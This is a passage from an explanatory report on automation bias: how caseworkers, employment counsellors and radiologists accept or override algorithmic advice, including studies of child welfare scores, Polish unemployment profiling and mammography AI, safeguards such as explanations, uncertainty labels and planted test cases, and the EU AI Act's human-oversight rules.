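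Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. In the top score band, they investigated reports with inflated scores less often than correctly scored ones. At lower scores, they treated the two much alike, as they would have if they had followed the score. Inflated scores may be harder to spot because nothing in the file stands out, whereas a worker who opens the file can easily notice a serious past incident that a low score doesn't reflect. Workers may also have been reluctant to dismiss a warning about a child.

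### Why workers did not share more of the errors

The call workers could look up the same records that the algorithm should have used, and they had the caller's account. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was a key protection, along with the time and freedom to use it. The workers had learned to screen reports before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. Staff who start their careers with the score may become less skilled at this.

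The tool did not explain the score or show the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the inputs might have helped workers spot a false zero, or might have led them to trust the summary and stop checking the original records.

Workers could avoid a score's error without noticing that the score was wrong. A worker who gave the file and the call enough weight would have investigated many of these families anyway. The fault also did not affect families at random. A false zero can only replace something on record, so the scores that were too low probably belonged mostly to families with longer histories, whom workers may have been inclined to investigate whatever the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that deliberately showing workers wrong scores in a randomised trial would be unethical.

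The fault is also a poor test of whether the same cases mislead both the model and the workers. A worker can correct a missing input fairly easily from the file, but a model can misjudge a family even when every input is right. If the records are misleading, a worker who reads them may make the same mistake. The Allegheny analysis could not detect most such errors, because it mainly measured workers' decisions against the algorithm's own corrected score.

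Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues later analysed four years of the county's screening decisions and interviewed workers for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). The workers' decisions reduced the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated to 9 percentage points, from the 20 that following the algorithm alone would have produced. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes this as workers overriding erroneous decisions, but a smaller gap does not show that each override was right.

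The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a two-year study of a child welfare agency where caseworkers relied heavily on algorithmic tools for high-stakes decisions. Heavy reliance alone doesn't show how many of the tools' errors they accepted, but the Allegheny result can't be generalized to every agency, because reliance can be heavier elsewhere.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. The trial covered 4,681 children and randomized whether staff could see a family's scores. The score, again from 1 to 20, predicted whether the agency would remove a child from home within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation.

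Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. They first heard the full allegation read aloud. One member, usually the supervisor, then looked up the score, and the team discussed the case until everyone agreed. This order resembles sequential reading, but the team did not record a decision before seeing the score, so nobody can compare the final decision with any opinion members formed while listening.

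Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer later hospital admissions with injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17, though chance could explain that difference (p = 0.068). A broader index of hospital visits that can indicate abuse or neglect also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The teams did not investigate more families overall, so they seem to have been better at choosing which ones to visit. Investigators recorded injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the score was available and 6% when it was not.

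The teams did not achieve this by following the score, since the chance of an investigation hardly depended on it, whether or not the team could see it. A high score often reflects a long history with the agency, and a family that an investigator has just visited may gain little from another visit. But a first allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation even if the family has no history and a low score.

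Grimon and Mills suggest that the score instead changed what the teams discussed. The teams' notes mentioned siblings or custody more often, by 4.1 percentage points, and used words about time, such as "new" or "prior", more often, by 4.3 points. The health benefits were concentrated in complex cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Because the score condensed the family's history into a number, the teams may have had more attention left to consider how the new allegation fitted that history.

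This is a more favourable kind of influence than the pull towards the AI's answer in many medical experiments. If teams use a score to decide what to look into, they can benefit from it without adopting its errors. But the average could hide cases in which they did adopt them. When the score was unavailable, teams investigated Black children with below-median scores far more often than other children with similar scores, but the two rates were similar when it was available. The teams' decisions do seem to have moved closer to the score here.

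That may have spared families needless investigations, but any child whose score was wrongly low would have been more likely to be overlooked. Grimon and Mills detected no increase in harm among these children, but the whole trial included only 170 Black children, so they could easily have missed an increase.

In a newer trial, staff acted more directly on the scores. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomised whether supervisors in Northampton County saw a score alongside the usual records for 4,752 child referrals. When supervisors saw the score, the agency placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, with little change for children at lower risk. There were also fewer new reports of maltreatment.

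Fewer new reports are an encouraging but imperfect sign of safety, because placing a child in foster care changes who sees the child and might report a concern. Grimon and Mills found no significant fall in new reports in Colorado, although their hospital index improved, and they consider such reports a noisy measure. Neither trial shows how often staff and the algorithm missed the same child.

### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

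Polish employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018), in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, explain that the third profile shut people with the lowest supposed "employment potential" out of most training and job programmes. About a third of the unemployed received this profile and had no right of appeal.

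The algorithm scored the answers to 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor entered the rest after an interview. The counsellor could then change the resulting profile, but did so in only 0.58% of cases. Nearly half of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how to do it but rarely did.

To change a profile, the counsellor had to type a justification. The counsellor also saw an on-screen warning that the system recorded every change, and the ministry could check them. Counsellors had little time for this. In 2014 each was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people, and in 2015 most interviews lasted no more than four minutes.

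The low rate is weak evidence that the profiles were right. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the algorithm relied on unreliable data and a misapplied statistical model. They do not give a simple error rate, and the right profile for each person is hard to determine. But if the algorithm had put even 10% of people in the wrong profile, changing 0.58% of results could have corrected at most about 1 in 17 of those errors.

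*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that the counsellors were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it openly. Some worked around it without leaving a visible correction, so the 0.58% figure understates how much discretion they used.

Counsellors had a lot of discretion because they supplied most of the answers. They could rephrase a question, skip it if they thought they knew the answer, or choose the nearest option when none fitted. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor chose "too much competition" for someone whose main problem was having no address.

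Errors could also pass from the counsellor to the algorithm, which made the counsellor's check less independent. If a counsellor wrongly assumed that someone did not want to work, the counsellor's answers could carry that assumption into the algorithm, and the resulting profile would then appear to confirm it. Hiding the profile until the counsellor had made a separate judgement would not have prevented this kind of shared error, because the same person's opinion would have shaped both the profile and the judgement.

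### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Officials may also accept an algorithm's advice more readily about some people than about others. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) use the term "selective adherence" for people's greater inclination to follow advice that matches a stereotype. They found it in an experiment with members of the Dutch public, who showed it about as much with a human expert's advice as with an algorithm's.

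Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find selective adherence when they repeated the experiment with civil servants. By then, the Netherlands was dealing with a scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. Civil servants may also have been less prone to selective adherence even before the scandal.

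If officials follow an algorithm's advice mainly when it matches a stereotype, the errors they share with the algorithm will fall mostly on the stereotyped group. An agency that tracked only its overall override rate could miss this, because officials might still correct many errors about other people.

### Information, time and the cost of disagreeing

Caseworkers in Allegheny County and Colorado could disagree with a score much more easily than Polish counsellors could change a profile.

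| | Allegheny County | Colorado trial | Polish employment offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information beyond the score | The call and the full records | The call, the records and colleagues' views | A short interview, much of which fed the algorithm |
| Time | Enough to inspect the records | 15 minutes or more for about a quarter of cases | At most 4 minutes for most interviews in 2015 |
| Cost of disagreeing | Supervisor's approval to drop a mandatory report | No penalty | Written reason, which the ministry could check |
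| Disagreement | Workers dropped 34% of mandatory reports | Investigations hardly depended on the score | Counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles |

These comparisons can't show which difference mattered most. Polish counsellors had less independent information and less time, disagreeing was more trouble for them, and they were making a very different kind of decision. Having to give a reason probably doesn't fully explain their reluctance to disagree, since Kentucky's judges often overrode recommendations under a similar rule. But a judge could give a reason in two words, while a Polish counsellor had people waiting and a ministry that might examine the justification.

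*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that research on oversight has concentrated on people's cognitive limitations and neglected their working conditions. The Polish case supports this. A counsellor may recognise that a profile is wrong and still leave it in place, much as a radiologist may follow up a false mark for legal reasons. Teaching that counsellor about automation bias would do little unless the office also made profiles easier to change.

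Allegheny's approval rule helps prevent workers from dismissing a child whom the algorithm correctly scores as high risk, but it also makes them more likely to investigate a family because of a false alarm. The trial did not test a rule requiring the Colorado agency to investigate every family above a certain score, but Grimon and Mills estimated what such a rule would do. They concluded that teams free to depart from the score probably did better than they would have under such a rule, both in protecting children and in treating groups fairly.

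Some researchers use the rate of overrides to judge whether human oversight is real. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), which compares six American systems including Allegheny's, takes this approach. A very low rate, like the Polish one, is a reasonable warning sign. But the rate doesn't count informal workarounds, and when it is high, most of the overrides may be bad decisions, as they were for many of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city.

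The overrides in Allegheny County look better than that. Workers dropped 43% of the reports that the screen had labelled mandatory because of a fault, compared with 34% of all reports labelled mandatory. They were therefore somewhat more likely to reject a false label than a correct one, but they still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled families.

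## Displays, warnings and training meant to prevent shared errors

Many proposed safeguards leave the AI's output on the screen and are meant to make reviewers use it more critically. Ideally, reviewers would then accept wrong advice less often and correct advice just as often. A safeguard that only makes them more sceptical can do harm by leading them to reject correct advice too.

In the invented example of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who saw the AI's output after making a first judgement gave up 25 right answers, corrected 75 wrong ones and ended with 150 errors. Suppose a safeguard made this reviewer half as willing to switch, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. The reviewer and the AI would share about 48 errors instead of 60, but the reviewer's total errors would rise from 150 to 175 because the reviewer would reject half of the useful corrections. A good test of a safeguard therefore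 measures responses to right and wrong advice separately.

### Explanations and attitudes

An explanation should help reviewers catch an error by showing what the AI based its answer on. For example, if a heat map highlights a harmless fold of skin, a radiologist has a reason to reject the AI's warning.

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, tested the effects of explanations and attitudes with 92 radiologists, who assigned a BI-RADS category to each breast in 15 mammograms. The researchers made up the AI's 30 suggestions and made 8 of them wrong by one or two categories. To test explanations, they gave some radiologists only the suggestion, let others also open a heat map, and let a third group open both the heat map and a bar chart of how much features such as a lump's shape had supposedly contributed to the AI's answer.

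Across the study, radiologists chose the right category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. The explanations did not significantly affect their errors. Radiologists opened the heat map in 83% of the cases that had one, but looked at the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9%, so the chart could have had little effect. A senior radiologist had drawn the heat maps by hand, so they may have looked more sensible than the ones a real AI produces when it is wrong.

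Other radiologists in the study watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both before they started, while a control group saw no video. The videos had no significant effect on errors either, although a critical attitude might make people check suggestions more carefully.

This is weak evidence that explanations and attitudes don't matter. Each of the seven groups had about 13 radiologists and saw only about 100 wrong suggestions, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points between two groups. The researchers also compared errors across all the suggestions, so they could have missed an effect if radiologists accepted fewer right suggestions as well as fewer wrong ones. The 16% figure for missed cancers that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite from this pilot appears to be the share of all decisions in which the radiologist chose too low a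 category, whether the AI was right or wrong.

Other experiments with heat maps have had mixed results. Radiologists in Cologne had a heat map and still followed many wrong suggestions. In Milan, altered categories misled radiologists about half as often when they had heat maps, though practice may have contributed to the drop. In Sarah Jabbour's experiment, biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points without explanations and 9 points with them, a difference that chance could explain.

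Plain-language explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. In the dermatology experiment led by Orson Xu, they seem to have had this effect on lay people but not on physicians. Explanations are most useful to people who know enough to find the flaws in them, though these people may also have the least need for explanations.

### Confidence scores and uncertainty labels

Thomas Dratsch, who led the Cologne experiment, suggested to RSNA that AI systems could show the probability of each output. Reviewers could then concentrate on the uncertain ones. A probability alone may not be enough, though, because the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw the AI's probabilities and its output still did harm when it was uncertain.

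*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that gives radiologists more direct guidance. The system, presented at the RSNA's annual meeting in December 2026, sorts mammograms into three zones. Positive predictions are reliable in the "rule-in" zone, and negative predictions are reliable in the "rule-out" zone. In the uncertain zone, the system suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment.

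| Reading method | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| AI with uncertainty zones | 95% | 94.6% |

Negative predictive value is the share of women with a negative result who do not have cancer. Human readers evidently took part, since the study included unassisted reading and Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, called for larger reader studies. Hall does not give the number of readers or mammograms.

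The negative predictive values imply that about half of the women in the study had cancer, so they don't apply to ordinary screening. Fewer than 1 in 100 women have cancer there, and the value would be above 99% for all three methods. The study also found no significant difference in specificity or in the overall ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue, which is odd given the 33-point gain in sensitivity. The study may have been small, or the zones may mainly have made readers more willing to recall women.

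Hall reports no separate results for cases where the AI was wrong. Uncertainty labels should help reviewers catch the AI's errors only if most of those errors are labeled "uncertain". Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, and reviewers catch 40 of them without labels. With labels, they catch 65% of the errors marked uncertain, because they judge those cases for themselves, but only 20% of the errors marked reliable, because the label reassures them. If 80 of the errors are marked uncertain, reviewers catch 56. If only 40 are marked uncertain, they catch 38, slightly fewer than without labels.

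AI makes confident errors often enough to matter. In the Dutch study that left uncertain mammograms to radiologists, the AI's sensitivity was 85.4% when it was certain, according to RSNA. It therefore missed about one in seven cancers in those cases. Two radiologists reading together had a sensitivity of 88.9%. The study used past examinations, and *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* notes that it could not capture how radiologists might change their behaviour.

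Some mammography software attaches its confidence scores to the marks on the image. These scores can help a radiologist dismiss a doubtful mark, but they can't help the radiologist find a cancer that the software didn't mark.

### Withholding advice

An AI can also give no answer when it is likely to be wrong. The reviewer then judges the case alone, with no wrong answer to follow. The German PRAIM software did something similar for mammograms it scored in the middle of its range.

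When an AI withholds some answers, people may also treat its other answers differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this online with 455 people, who made eight personal finance decisions such as choosing a credit card. They picked an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice.

The AI advised one group on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when it judged its advice useful. In two of the middle decisions, chosen at random, this group saw only the message "No advice available." Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the table shows how often they switched to the recommended option.

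| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skills highly (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Withholding some advice had a significantly more positive effect on people who considered themselves skilled than on everyone else (p = 0.016). The small fall among everyone else could be due to chance. When the AI always gave advice, the self-rated experts accepted less of it as the experiment went on, and withholding some of it seems to have prevented this decline. They also reported about 20% less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice, and Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that evaluating every recommendation had tired them.

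All the advice in this experiment was correct, so it can't show whether people would also accept more wrong advice. If the self-rated experts' acceptance of wrong advice rose as much as their acceptance of correct advice did, an AI would have to withhold more than about 28% of its wrong answers before these experts followed fewer wrong answers in total. A real system could well withhold that many, but the experiment withheld advice at random and did not test such a system.

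The participants were also members of the public, and their perceived skill mattered rather than the accuracy of their first answers. In a hospital, withholding the AI's advice would leave radiologists without help on many of the cases that people also find hard.

### Boxes and records

A box around a suspicious area lets a reader check that area instead of searching the whole image for whatever the AI found. Bernstein and colleagues added boxes in the last of their four sessions with chest X-rays, where the made-up AI outlined an area on every X-ray it called abnormal.

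When the AI called a cancer normal, radiologists missed it in 20.7% of readings with the boxes and 33.0% without them (p = 0.04). With the boxes, they also ordered follow-up for more of the patients whose cancers the AI had correctly flagged. The boxes therefore seem to have made radiologists less likely to accept wrong advice and more likely to accept right advice. The paper also lists among its key points a fall in unnecessary follow-up after the AI's false alarms, from 86.0% to 80.5%, but chance could explain that difference (p = 0.19).

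The result for missed cancers is hard to interpret because the AI drew no box on those X-rays in any session. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images and so left radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones. Practice is at least as likely an explanation, since the radiologists had already read the same X-rays three times. The difference is also only two or three readings out of 20. Experience with older mammography software counts against the attention explanation, because readers seem to have taken a missing mark as reassurance.

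A hospital could instead try to reduce the pressure to agree by not keeping the AI's results. This made only a small difference in the same experiment, and without them the hospital can't later count how often the AI and the radiologist were both wrong.

### Warnings and training

A warning that an AI is wrong in 1 case in 10 should stop reviewers from trusting it too much, but they still won't know which cases are wrong. The warning is a reason to discount all of the AI's advice, which would have the same drawback as the general scepticism in the invented example. The written cautions that Wisconsin requires with COMPAS scores have this weakness too.

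People who know that an AI is fallible still follow its mistakes. Before each session with the AI, the radiologists in Bernstein's experiment heard that its accuracy rating was above 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This was true of the made-up AI results they saw, but the wrong ones still misled them. The experiment had no group without this information, so the warning may have helped a little.

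A more specific warning about what the AI tends to miss might work better. For example, the AI in the German third-reader study missed several triple-negative cancers. A radiologist who knew this would have a reason to look for such cancers even when the screen showed no marks.

Training could teach readers to recognise such patterns. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*, a review, recommends showing radiologists and radiographers real examples of the AI's results so that they learn its strengths and weaknesses. This is more practical than a general lecture about automation bias, but the review does not measure whether it helps readers catch more errors.

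Doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken a course that included such training, yet those who received flawed advice from ChatGPT did much worse than the others. The course may still have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained physicians, so it could not test this.

### Known-answer test cases

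A hospital can't easily tell from its ordinary records whether radiologists still catch the AI's errors, because it doesn't know which cases the AI got wrong. It could find out by mixing old cases with known answers into the radiologists' regular work, some with a wrong AI output. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

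Planted cases would avoid the ethical problem that De-Arteaga and colleagues raised about deliberately showing child-protection workers wrong scores, if the hospital removed each case before anyone acted on the report. No patient would be waiting for a decision on them.

As in a reader study, the hospital would need to show some readers the same cases without the AI's output, to separate the output's influence from the effect of cases that are hard for both the AI and people. It would also need to plant cases with correct outputs, to check that readers had not started rejecting every output.

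Small samples make it hard to tell whether a radiologist's detection rate has fallen. If a radiologist catches 60% of 50 planted errors, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. If the hospital plants another 50 the next year, it could only just detect a fall to 40% and would probably miss a fall to 50%. Pooling results across a whole department would give a much more precise figure but would hide differences between individuals.

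In breast screening, the planted cases could also change the behaviour the hospital wants to measure. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year might see about 25 cancers. Fifty planted cancers would triple that number, and readers who see more cancer may become quicker to recall women.

Planted cases might reduce shared errors as well as measure them if the software showed the right answer immediately after each one. Radiologists rarely get feedback that quickly in screening. However, if planted errors were far more common than real ones, radiologists might learn to distrust an AI that is usually right.

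### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in criminal proceedings, asylum and education. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider that develops such a system to help its overseers stay alert to the risk of trusting its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard, override or reverse it.

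Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but not to prevent it. Awareness is a modest goal, since warnings and videos have achieved little in experiments. The Act's article on human oversight does not limit how often overseers may accept wrong outputs, prescribe a test to measure this, or specify whether they should record a judgement before seeing the AI's.

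The Act requires the provider to enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but this bias also depends on conditions the provider doesn't control. The hospital or agency using the system decides how much time reviewers have and what happens to them if they disagree with it. The Act requires these organizations to assign oversight to competent people, but doesn't give them the provider's specific duty about automation bias.

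Laux and Ruschemeier add that the rule will be hard to enforce, because in many decisions nobody can establish the right answer. They suggest that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias, to give providers more definite guidance.

Most of those standards don't exist yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cites their late preparation as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

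The amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new schedule covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 14. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as those in criminal proceedings. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, a category that included medical devices in the original Act, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research.

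An amendment has weakened the Act's training requirements. Providers and users of AI originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support the development of that knowledge, but they don't have to achieve any particular result.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more than one human check only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities. The article doesn't require either person to compare the faces before seeing the AI's match, so the same wrong match could influence both.
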